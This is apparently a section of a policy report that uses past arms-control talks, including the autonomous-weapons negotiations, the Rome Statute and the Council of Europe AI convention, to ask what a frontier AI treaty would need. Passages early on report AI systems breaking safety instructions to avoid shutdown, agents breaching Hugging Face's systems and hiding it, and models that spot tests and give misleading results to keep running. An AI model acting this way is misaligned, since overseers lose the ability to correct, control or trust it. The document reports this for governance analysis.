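The countries at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) wrote the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with more than 100 other contributors. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs the report. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated someone to its advisory panel. Governments can therefore comment on the report, but the writers have full discretion over its content. That protects the science, though it also means that no government has to accept the findings.

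The 2026 edition came out on 3 February and has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's briefing of the same name. Its writers had published two interim updates in late 2025, according to the website Dear Hueman (2026). The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes on its page about it.

The other body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly appointed 40 of them to three-year terms, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The members, including two from the United States and two from China, serve in a personal capacity. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the Filipino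 journalist Maria Ressa, so the two assessments are less independent of each other than they may seem.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In the report, the panel describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It may document what scientists agree and disagree about, but it does not set rules or enforce standards. Members broadly agreed with the report, though none had to endorse every point.

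Several of its findings matter for a treaty. Most countries lack the expertise to assess the leading models. No reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Dozens of governance instruments are already in use, but their users rarely measure whether they work.

The panel can also respond to events. Its first thematic brief, of 21 September, examined an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives two explanations. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents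 to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they did. Both may be true, but rules requiring better security around tests would address the first, while the second might require limits on how companies train models.

Such findings are hard to keep separate from advice. The Next Web (2026) reports that the panel called for stronger independent evaluation and common standards, which comes close to a recommendation. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. A panel that began drafting treaty articles would risk its credibility. Someone else therefore has to turn the panel's findings into technical options for negotiators,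 and governments have not yet given any body that job.

### The facts a frontier AI text would need

Suppose a treaty required safety tests before developers could release certain models, and limited the largest training runs. Its drafters would need answers to at least these questions.

| Question | Settled by late 2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Whom would the rules affect? | American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading models | Which other developers could catch up, and when |
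| Can AI agents break safety instructions? | Yes, in laboratories and in at least one real incident | How often they do so, and how much worse it could get |
| What should the rules measure? | Developers and evaluators can measure computation and performance on particular tasks | Which measurements best predict danger |
| Can inspectors trust safety tests? | Leading models can sometimes recognise that they are in a test | How to correct the results for this |
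| Can outsiders verify training? | Most of the largest AI computing facilities are in two countries | How to tell permitted training from prohibited training without exposing secrets |

**What to measure.** A compute threshold is attractive because computation can be expressed as a number, as seismic magnitude could in 1960. But the number could mislead in the same way, because the same amount of computation can produce models with quite different abilities. A capability threshold is closer to what governments care about, but they would have to agree on the tests. The ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking AI models in March 2025, and a Chinese state-backed academy is leading the work to turn it into a testing system, according to Stokel-Walker. He points out that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe. The UN panel adds that the governance problem is shifting from models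 to agents. A model may be fairly harmless in a chat window but much more dangerous with access to passwords and the internet, so testing the model alone could miss the risk.

Experts need to agree on whether to trust safety tests. People normally interpret a safety test on the assumption that the model will behave the same way afterwards. If the model can recognise the test, good results may show only that it behaves well when someone is checking. The UN panel warns that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results that favour their continued operation. Critics faulted the 1958 experts for ignoring the possibility that a government might hide an explosion. AI experts have to consider both that a developer might cheat and that the model itself might produce misleading results. More realistic tests and monitoring after release could help, but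 nobody has shown that they solve the problem.

Verifying AI training poses a problem similar to the one VEREX faced. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre and its power supply, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors could examine computing records on site, but developers would resist this for much the same reasons as the drug companies did. A technical group could assess declarations, satellite images, chip records and inspections against criteria close to VEREX's six. It should then go further than VEREX and run trials in which one team tries to hide a training run and another tries to find it. No intergovernmental group appears to have done this yet.

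### Whether to wait for better evidence

The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to make important decisions about AI but may get it too late to act. Ressa told UN News that "the cost of waiting is rising" (interview reproduced in Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, 2026).

There is a strong case for waiting until the technical facts are better understood. The 1958 experts on detecting nuclear tests extrapolated from one underground explosion, and when their estimates were revised, opponents could use the error against the whole treaty. The seismic magnitude limit proposed in 1960 would have unintentionally burdened one side far more than the other. An early AI treaty could similarly adopt a test that models learn to pass, or a threshold that soon becomes outdated, and governments might then find it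 hard to agree on a replacement. It could also slow useful work in medicine and science to prevent harms that turn out to be unlikely.

But waiting for the test ban also had a drawback, because governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests while they argued about whether they could detect them. Later evidence showed that monitoring was easier than the sceptics had thought, so uncertainty in 1959 was a poor reason to assume that a ban would fail. Seismologists had another advantage over AI researchers. Earthquakes did not change while they were being studied, so conclusions about them improved as more data came in. Ten years of tests on today's AI models might reveal little about the models of 2036.

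How long governments should wait before drafting depends on the rule. They already know enough to require developers to report serious incidents, because this duty does not depend on predicting what a model will do. The reports would also supply some of the missing evidence. Rules on safety tests could start with existing tests, as long as the text does not treat a pass as proof of safety. A binding limit on training needs more preparation, because a state that complies will want to know whether its rivals do too. Trials of ways to check compliance should begin well before negotiations on the limit.

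## Turning expert discussion into draft text: the autonomous weapons talks

The experts who discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW have worked mainly on wording, whereas the experts on nuclear tests and biological weapons worked mainly on what instruments and inspectors could detect. The CCW meetings began in 2014, making this the longest expert stage so far on rules related to AI. For almost a decade the experts agreed on little beyond general principles. Then a Dutch chairman gave them a draft to work on, and in September 2026 they adopted a set of elements by consensus. Two months later the CCW's parties asked for an instrument by 2028 but did not decide whether it should be a treaty.

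### A decade of discussion

In 2013 the parties agreed to hold informal expert talks on autonomous weapons, with a mandate only "to discuss the questions", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Three meetings took place between 2014 and 2016. At their five-yearly Review Conference in 2016, the parties created the GGE, which began work in 2017 with India in the chair. Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) credits India with leading the group towards eleven guiding principles, though delegations could not agree on how to define the weapons.

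Under the 2019 principles, international law takes precedence over any weapon system and people are responsible at all times for the use of these weapons, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. A government could accept both ideas without changing any of its weapons plans.

At the Review Conference of December 2021, Russia, the United States and others resisted a ban, and the parties sent the subject back to the experts. The Swiss delegation, also speaking for Germany, complained that some countries were misusing the consensus rule. Under the new mandate, the experts had to produce only "possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), a term that could cover almost anything.

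The group adopted a report in May 2023. At a session in March 2026, a Pakistani diplomat recalled that on the last night of negotiations, delegates were still being asked "Can you live with it?" at one or two in the morning, and that they ended up deleting almost everything. This account comes from a United Nations (2026) transcript, which was made by speech recognition and is not an official record. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) notes that the remaining text stated that governments must comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle.

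That November the parties told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Because the mandate left the instrument's nature open, Austria, which wanted a treaty, and Russia, which did not, could work on the same text. It was the group's first three-year mandate (Netherlands Permanent Representation in Geneva, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The parties hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, but it needed the third year.

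| Decision | What the parties asked for | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | An informal meeting to discuss the questions | Three expert meetings and their reports |
| 2016 | A formal group of government experts | Eleven guiding principles in 2019 |
| 2021 | Possible measures | A short report in 2023 |
| 2023 | Elements of an instrument | An agreed set of elements in September 2026 |
| 2026 | An instrument, with advice on its legal nature | Due by 2028 |

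### How the rolling text worked

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group for all three years, used the first session of 2024 to collect positions and proposed a rolling text at the second. He later told a preparatory meeting for the 2026 Review Conference, according to a United Nations transcript, that the text was a synthesis of states' proposals and the group's earlier work. The draft belonged to no single state, so no delegation had to start from a rival's paper. In den Bosch thought it had moved delegates from "political positioning" to legal, military and technological detail.

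He divided the text into five "boxes", each on a different subject:

- Box I characterised an autonomous weapon.
- Box II restated the existing law of war.
- Box III prohibited some systems, regulated others and dealt with human control.
- Box IV listed precautions such as legal reviews, testing and training.
- Box V covered responsibility and the investigation of incidents.

This let the chair revise one subject without reopening the others. In March 2025, for example, he issued new versions of Boxes I and II on one day and of Box III on the next, according to the list in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). (Reaching Critical Will is the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, and it campaigns for a treaty.)

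The group had agreed only provisionally to the wording of its 18 December 2025 draft, although the draft looked almost finished. That version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has only one pair of square brackets, whereas the last draft of the biological weapons protocol had more than 1,000. The opening note of the *Rolling text* says that no part has consensus until every part does. A delegation could therefore accept a paragraph in December and reject it in September if it disliked the rest of the deal.

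The chair's method also partly explains the lack of brackets. Where delegations disagreed, he usually wrote a compromise instead of printing the rival versions side by side. This kept the text readable but made the remaining objections harder to see.

For example, the chair wrote a background paper on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which delegations discussed at an informal consultation in June 2025. Australia, Brazil, Germany, Britain and others supported the phrase, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Austria and Belgium would have preferred the stronger word "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase, and the Americans argued that it was new and that the law of war did not require it. The phrase was still in the December text, without brackets.

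The group met formally for 30 days, ten in each year, and the chair held informal meetings in between. He met delegations individually and consulted the parties and the observers in separate groups. The observers included states outside the CCW, international organisations and campaigners. Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that the chair took them through the latest changes at an online meeting on 28 January 2026.

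Informal meetings let diplomats test a concession without making it official. But these meetings leave less of a public record, and a small delegation may not have the staff to attend them all. Austria said in March 2026 that the informal meetings were hard for some delegations, and asked the chair to summarize the discussions in formal session. Campaigners also had to rely on the chair or friendly governments to learn what the parties had said.

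Governments also needed time to review the text. Russia asked for the draft report by early June because several ministries would have to examine it and summer holidays were coming. The chair issued a revised rolling text on 5 June and the draft report on 7 July, according to the document list of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026). More informal consultations followed in Geneva in August, according to the United Nations' *Informal consultations on GGE LAWS* (2026).

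In den Bosch also put off debate about what should happen after September for as long as he could. He told delegations in March that he did not want the group to discuss it, because the Review Conference could decide. This was sensible. If experts had argued about a treaty every week, they would have had less time for the text, and opponents of a treaty would have had more reason to resist each paragraph.

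### How the characterisation changed

The rules would cover only systems that met the description in Box I. Delegates called that description a characterisation rather than a definition, which left them freer to change it later.

The chair issued a revised Box I during the September 2025 session, and delegations discussed it on Thursday. On Friday, they discussed the ICRC's wording on the weapons' critical functions (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). The 18 December version described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks.

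Three short additions dealt with possible loopholes:

- A system was still covered if a person had set the parameters of its targets.
- It was still covered if someone could use it without killing anyone, for example to destroy equipment.
- States could later modify the characterisation or exclude some types of system.

The only brackets in the December text were around the opening words of this paragraph, which limited the characterisation to the CCW and to these elements. Some states evidently worried that others would quote the characterisation elsewhere. Another of the chair's versions, which Sari (2026) quotes, refers to "a human operating the system" instead of "a human operator".

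The characterisation became paragraph 25 of the draft report and was still unsettled in the last week. The chair circulated new suggestions for it on 31 August 2026. On 3 September he issued a revised draft of the whole report but asked delegations not to discuss paragraph 25 yet, because he was still working on it.

On the evening of 4 September, shortly before the report's adoption, he put the paragraph on a screen and read out how the group understood it. The United Nations transcript shows that the key words were now "is capable of", and that the system's purpose and primary function did not matter. Some delegations had proposed wording based on either, but the group had not adopted it.

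This choice avoided a problem that had troubled earlier negotiators. When a rule depends on a weapon's purpose, an army can claim that its weapon is for something else. The CCW's definition of an anti-personnel mine and its ban on blinding lasers both have this problem. Under paragraph 25, a drone that can find and attack targets by itself is an autonomous weapon even if its maker sells it for reconnaissance.

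The part about human-set parameters had also grown more complicated, and now distinguished between a set of *potential* targets and a *specific group* of targets. If an officer sees a column of six tanks and sends a weapon to attack those six, she has chosen a specific group, and the chair's explanation implies that this may take the weapon outside the characterisation. If she sends it to search a valley and attack any tanks it finds, the weapon selects among potential targets, and the characterisation covers it. The distinction would be harder to draw if the column had split up or mixed with other vehicles by the time the weapon arrived.

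The chair could have added this explanation to the paragraph, but every added sentence would have needed consensus, so reading it into the record was quicker. If a later treaty copies paragraph 25, lawyers may cite his statement as preparatory work. The statement would carry less weight than the text itself, and some governments may dispute it.

Both sides of the wider argument could accept the result. The United States said that the group had long been unable to agree on a characterisation and called this one flexible and clear. Italy liked that it was broad enough to refine in later negotiations.

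### What the group lost in the last week

When the session opened on 31 August, in den Bosch told delegates that their task was to deliver a set of elements, "nothing less, but also nothing more" (United Nations, 2026). His revised draft came on 3 September, leaving them a day and a half to work on it. He asked for short first reactions and reminded them that the report could not contain everything 128 parties wanted. Because the paragraphs on human control were so closely linked, he moved them from the open session to an informal one that evening.

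Most of the first reactions were favourable. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of that day, South Korea, Canada and France were ready to accept the draft as it stood. Switzerland regarded it as the minimum for moving forward and warned that further deletions could put the whole package at risk. The American delegate thought the draft was a sound basis for further work but wanted to check that it described the law correctly, since states are party to different treaties.

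The chair had already deleted an important paragraph of the December text, under which states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" systems that they could not use lawfully. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it was treaty language. Changing it to "should" risked turning existing legal duties into mere advice, so he removed the paragraph and said that it might return in negotiations on an instrument. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the report.

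More of the draft text disappeared before the talks ended. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Making and transferring unlawful systems | States "shall refrain" | Paragraph deleted |
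| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References removed |
| Ethics | Commanders should give it due regard | Reference removed |
| Applicable law | International law, especially the law of war | Only the law of war, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Technical qualities | Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | References removed |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |

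Some of these cuts came very late. On 3 September Armenia welcomed the draft's safeguards on reliability, but Human Rights Watch found no reference to reliability in the version the group adopted about a day later.

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty, so it has reason to stress what the text lost, but several governments gave similar accounts. Austria told the preparatory meeting the following week that the outcome was well below its expectations. It said the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had made last-minute demands for fundamental changes to three years' work. Panama regretted that the text lacked practical guidance on human control and the reference to ethics. France was more positive but listed subjects that needed further work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission.

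The United States blamed a lack of time for the gaps. That may explain the gap on modified weapons, a technical subject on which legal opinions differ, but it is a weaker explanation for the loss of "ethical considerations", which delegations had seen in the draft for months.

In March, Belgium had feared a "deleting through consensus spree" and suggested a report that would preserve the rolling text without requiring every state to endorse every word. Austria and Pakistan leaned towards an annex, where the 2019 principles had gone. Russia wanted the agreed points in the report's conclusions, which is where they ended up. As conclusions of the whole group, they carry more authority than a chairman's paper would. But every state had to accept every paragraph, so any state could demand cuts on the last night.

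### Agreeing with reservations

Shortly before the report was adopted, Türkiye noted that the text used the word "must" in at least six paragraphs. It said it would accept the word only as a description of duties that each state already had under treaties it had joined. It pointed out that it was not a party to Additional Protocol I of 1977 and said it would not accept that these paragraphs reflected customary law.

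"Must" had been a useful compromise because it sounds firm but is less closely associated with treaties than "shall". However, as Türkiye's statement shows, one government can still read "you must review new weapons" as a rule for everybody, while another can read it as a reminder to those with an existing duty.

Türkiye added that references to human control should not require constant direct control of a weapon, and that nothing in the report should oblige anyone to share source code or training data. It also said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. It could still join the consensus because the mandate had left the nature of the instrument open.

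Portugal and France had tried to lower the stakes by reminding other delegations that the text was not a treaty and that this gave everyone more flexibility. But lawyers knew that governments, courts and campaigners might later cite it as evidence of what the law required, so states argued over the text almost as carefully as they would have over a binding one.

Before midnight on the last day, the chair suspended the meeting and proposed to "stop the clock", a familiar fiction that lets delegates continue after their time has run out. The official date of adoption is 4 September, but Human Rights Watch reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

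The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work would continue. A post on the website Articles of War argues that the report does little more than repeat the existing law of war. That criticism is fair for much of the text, but before September the group had never agreed on what an autonomous weapon was, and negotiators would struggle to write rules without an agreed description.

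### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations had been growing for a year. In November 2025, 46 states had declared the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). By early September 2026 the number was 76, including 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW, a majority. The UN General Assembly had also called on the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

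At the September preparatory meeting, Austria argued that another mandate to deliberate would solve nothing and asked for negotiations on a protocol. South Africa also wanted negotiations, but only inside the CCW. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. India asked for enough time to keep deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technologies. China wanted a mandate that everyone could accept.

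The United States did not oppose further work and suggested a mandate of several years, more sessions each year and subgroups on legal or technical questions. Panama doubted the value of more talks without negotiations and proposed that the group meet for no more than five days a year if the old mandate simply continued.

Panama also raised a way around the deadlock. Article 8 of the CCW lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol, and the supporters had a majority. But the conference would still have needed consensus to adopt a protocol, because the same article requires it to follow the procedure that states used to adopt the convention itself.

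The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

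Diplomats told reporters that some of the conference's formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedural rules, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The parties never got to their planned review of how well states were carrying out the convention. A year earlier, their annual meeting had lasted 31 minutes and skipped its general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

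The final argument over wording lasted until after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", the conference's Swiss president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. (InfoCom calls him Julien Thoeni, but Anews gives his surname as Thorneycroft.) The parties settled on "elaborate". The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

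### Was it a significant achievement?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she admitted that it could be seen as either a partial success or a partial failure. She stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The president also called it an achievement after more than ten years of discussion.

The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states in a UN committee had supported a call to negotiate an instrument the month before. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International complained that governments had put the problem off for two more years. An unnamed diplomat whose country wants new law gave perhaps the most balanced verdict, telling reporters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

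Nakamitsu has a reasonable case if one compares the mandate with earlier ones. The experts had to elaborate measures in 2021 and formulate elements in 2023, and now they have to produce an instrument. Russia had wanted a forum for discussion in September, so it accepted more than it had asked for.

The critics have the better case on what is likely to happen next. The new mandate does not change who can block the text. States that cut the elements in September can cut the articles in 2028 and refuse to recommend a binding form. Supporters may then have to choose between a weak text that everyone accepts and a stronger one that would be blocked. Some observers and former military officials already want states to prepare for a process outside the CCW, as the supporters of a landmine ban did in 1996. South Africa, South Korea and India have warned against splitting the talks.

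The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The December text prohibited systems whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It did not prohibit weapons that target people, and only recommended restricting autonomous weapons to military objects. A two-year mandate could still close that gap, but the text became weaker in the last week of the previous mandate.

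Activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not widely. According to bdnews24 (2026), In den Bosch warned in March that governments would be "overtaken by technological developments" if they waited.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Chair-led drafting would probably work for frontier AI too. Governments could spend years describing their positions on safety tests, as they did on autonomous weapons before 2024. If a chair turns those positions into one text, governments have to say which sentences they object to. Leaving the text's legal status undecided would also help bring in the United States and China, though Türkiye's statement suggests that some states would still argue over verbs.

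The expert group should protect its draft from cuts on the last night of talks. One option, suggested by Belgium, is to keep the chair's full text alongside the shorter version that everyone accepts. Negotiators would then know which paragraphs had wide support and who had objected to them. Opponents might resist including the full text even as an annex, but they would have to explain why other states should not be allowed to read it.

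The words "is capable of" would also be useful, because they would cover a model with a dangerous ability that nobody intended. But abilities are harder to establish for a general-purpose model than for most weapons. A drone either can or cannot attack without an operator, at least in principle, while a model may succeed at a dangerous task one time in twenty, or only after someone has given it better tools. The characterisation would have to specify a test and a level of performance, and experts would need to update both.

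The largest difference is that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. Every government in the CCW talks accepted that armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians, whoever or whatever chooses the target. When delegations could not agree on a new rule, they could restate an existing one and still adopt a paragraph. This kept the talks going, but it also gave Russia a respectable argument that existing law was enough.

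Frontier AI has no comparable body of international law. No worldwide treaty specifies when a developer must test a model or stop training it. An expert group could not fill its report by restating existing duties, so it would have to agree on something new or admit that it had failed. Opponents of new rules would also find it harder to argue that the law already deals with the problem.

Rules on frontier AI would also apply to different parties. Most of the duties in the elements fall on states and their armed forces, which have a chain of command. Private companies build frontier models, often test them in secret and sell them to millions of users. Türkiye's concern about source code and training data was a side issue in the weapons talks, but in talks about frontier AI, access to that information could determine whether anyone can check compliance.

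## Handing the draft to the negotiating conference

The CCW's experts have until 2028 to produce an instrument, and the parties will then have to decide what to do with it. At the end of any successful expert stage, the specialists hand their text to diplomats, who begin to change it under instructions from their governments.

Negotiators can strengthen or weaken an expert draft. Diplomats made the 1998 Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, considerably stronger than the legal experts' first draft. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which governments adopted in 2024, was weaker than its experts had recommended.

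### What to settle at the handover

A conference needs to know which text it is amending. If the experts' draft is the official basis, a paragraph usually stays in unless somebody proposes to change it, and critics have to write an alternative. According to the United Nations' *Documents of the plenary*, the draft rules for the Rome conference made the preparatory committee's text the "basic proposal" but let states submit other proposals. Diplomats can even replace a basic text altogether, as Pakistan's late rewriting of Protocol II in 1977 shows.

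The rules should also specify who may amend the text and how. At Rome, states normally had to submit proposals in writing no later than the day before the meeting that would discuss them, which gave small delegations at least an evening to read them. A drafting committee of 25 members could edit the wording but not reopen debate on the substance.

Experts who stay on for the negotiations can explain why the draft contains an odd phrase, though they may also defend it too stubbornly. Many of the coordinators who had led the preparatory talks kept their roles at Rome. Adriaan Bos of the Netherlands, who had led the preparatory committee, was also due to chair the conference's main committee, but he withdrew less than four weeks before the opening because he needed surgery. He recommended Philippe Kirsch, the legal adviser of Canada's foreign ministry, who took over.

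Delegations also need to know the decision rule before they start, because it affects how they bargain from the first day. The Rome rules required the conference to try for general agreement and to vote only if that failed. But the draft clauses on voting were still in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed, when they reached the conference, and interested delegations produced a compromise only about two weeks before the opening. Adopting the Statute would require a two-thirds majority of those voting, and that majority had to include more than half of the participating states.

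Finally, someone has to judge how much disagreement a conference can resolve in the time it has. The Rome draft had 166 pages and more than 1,700 bracketed passages, according to Inter Press Service's *Brackets Surround Proposed ICC Statute* (1998). The conference had five weeks, so delegates needed to settle about 68 passages every working day. After three weeks, more than 1,000 bracketed items or options remained, according to Inter Press Service's *Statute Mired in Political Minefield* (1998). At that pace, the rest would take roughly four more weeks, but only two were left.

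The delegates finished on time because many brackets depended on the same few disputes. Once delegates decide whether a prosecutor may open cases on her own, for example, they can settle every passage that depends on it. A convener should therefore count the separate political choices in a draft as well as the brackets.

### From the lawyers' draft to the Rome Statute

The project began in 1989, when Trinidad and Tobago asked the UN to study an international court for drug traffickers. The General Assembly gave the work to the International Law Commission, its body of legal experts. In 1994 the Commission completed a draft statute of 60 articles with commentaries and recommended a diplomatic conference (International Law Commission, 1994).

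Many governments liked the draft but wanted more preparation. An ad hoc committee discussed it at two sessions, in April and August 1995. The International Commission of Jurists' *International Criminal Court position paper* (1995), which supported a permanent court, described the first session as largely productive. A preparatory committee then took over with the stronger mandate of writing a text for a conference. It met six times between March 1996 and April 1998, for about 15 working weeks in all.

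By the end, the draft had grown from 60 articles to 116. Kirsch and Oosterveld recall in *Negotiating an Institution for the Twenty-First Century* that this was partly because several countries proposed procedures much like those of their own courts, sometimes out of national pride. The committee settled the structure of the statute and the court's relationship with national courts. It also merged elements of different legal traditions, which would have been hard to do in five weeks at Rome. But it left the main disputes about jurisdiction to the conference.

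Kirsch and the other officers of the main committee, known as the bureau, narrowed these disputes in stages, first issuing a discussion paper and then a proposal with fewer options. *The Rome Conference on an International Criminal Court* (1999), an account by members of the bureau, reports that delegations still disagreed about jurisdiction in the last week. The bureau therefore wrote a package that states had to accept or reject as a whole. The part on crimes and jurisdiction, the most disputed in the Statute, reached the drafting committee only informally.

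On the last day, India proposed amendments to make using nuclear weapons a war crime and to remove the Security Council's role. The United States proposed requiring a state's consent before the court could try that state's officials or agents. Norway moved that the conference take no action on either set of proposals, and won by 114 votes to 16 on India's and 113 to 17 on the United States'. Any of these changes could have undone the package of compromises, and many states that sympathised with India's ideas voted against discussing them.

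The conference then adopted the Statute on 17 July 1998 by 120 votes to seven, with 21 abstentions. Under the compromise on voting, 85 votes would have been enough. The United States had asked for a vote without a record of names, but it, China and Israel publicly declared that they had voted against the Statute.

### What changed most

| Question | The experts' draft of 1994 | The Rome Statute of 1998 |
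|---|---|---|
| Does a state accept the court's jurisdiction by joining? | Only for genocide | For all the main crimes, though it can refuse jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years |
| Whose consent does the court need? | The state where the crime took place, the state holding the suspect and any other state seeking to try the case | Either the state where the crime took place or the suspect's own state, unless the Security Council refers the case |
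| Can the Security Council keep a case out? | Yes, if it is dealing with the matter | It can only delay a case, and a veto lets the case go ahead |
| Who can start a case? | Certain member states or the Security Council | Any member state, the Security Council or the prosecutor |
| Which crimes are covered? | Genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity, aggression and treaty crimes such as drug trafficking | The first three, plus aggression once states had defined it |

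The negotiators dropped drug trafficking, the crime that prompted the project, but most of their other changes gave the court more power. Kirsch and Oosterveld point out that this is unusual, because negotiators often weaken a first draft. Kirsch ran the bureau and so has reason to present the result favorably, but anyone can check the changes by comparing the two texts.

Events between 1994 and 1998 help to explain them. The Security Council had set up courts for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, which showed that international trials could work. But each court covered only one conflict, and citizens of the major powers had little to fear from either. Many governments concluded that the Council should not control who faced trial. A large group of like-minded states, supported by a coalition of about a thousand non-governmental organisations, pressed for an independent court. Because the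 conference could vote, the United States and China could not stop these states.

The 1994 experts were probably also too cautious. They wrote a statute that powerful governments might accept, but most governments turned out to want more. The ICRC had made the opposite mistake with Protocol II, proposing more than governments would accept.

The package had drawbacks. The Statute's list of prohibited weapons omits nuclear, chemical and biological weapons because delegates could not agree to outlaw nuclear weapons, and many refused to ban the other two, the "poor man's" equivalents, if nuclear weapons stayed legal. When the Statute was adopted, Uruguay complained that the conference had not had enough time to resolve many issues (United Nations, 1998).

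Some unfinished work went to a new preparatory commission. It had to define the details of each crime and write the court's rules of procedure by 30 June 2000, and it finished both on time and by consensus. The commission could start from the Statute's definitions of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. States did not all agree on those crimes when they left Rome, but Kirsch and Oosterveld write that the commission solved some of the remaining problems without departing from the text. The Statute also listed aggression but did not define it, so the court could not yet try that crime.

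### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In September 2019 its Committee of Ministers, through which member governments take decisions, set up an expert committee called CAHAI. According to *The Council of Europe's Feasibility Study on AI*, CAHAI's mandate was to examine the "feasibility and potential elements" of a legal framework. It adopted a feasibility study in December 2020 and a list of possible elements a year later. In that list, which appears in the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), CAHAI recommended a binding treaty covering all sectors.

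The ministers took note of the elements and told a successor committee, CAI, to draw up a framework convention. CAI could therefore depart from the elements without explaining why. There was no separate diplomatic conference, so CAI both drafted and negotiated the text. It worked on the text from June 2022 to March 2024, according to EU Monitor. Governments could still object to any provision in the draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published that December, after the second of three readings. The ministers adopted the final text on 17 May 2024.

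According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), the negotiators were its 46 member states, the EU and eleven other states: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. China did not take part. Schwab and colleagues note that Cameroon and Ghana became observers only in 2025, after the text was final.

### The dispute over closed drafting

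Campaigners had attended all of CAHAI's meetings for two years, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy*. They lost much of that access under CAI. According to the explanatory report, 68 civil society and industry representatives took part in the negotiations as observers. But they could attend only the plenary sessions, one observer explains in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention*. The drafting group admitted only states that might sign the text.

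The United States had asked for this arrangement "to avoid countries' positions becoming public", according to a news report quoted in Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence*. CAIDP's *The CoE Convention on AI* criticises the drafting process for admitting states from outside the organisation but not civil society. It adds that those states seem to have had a decisive influence from the start.

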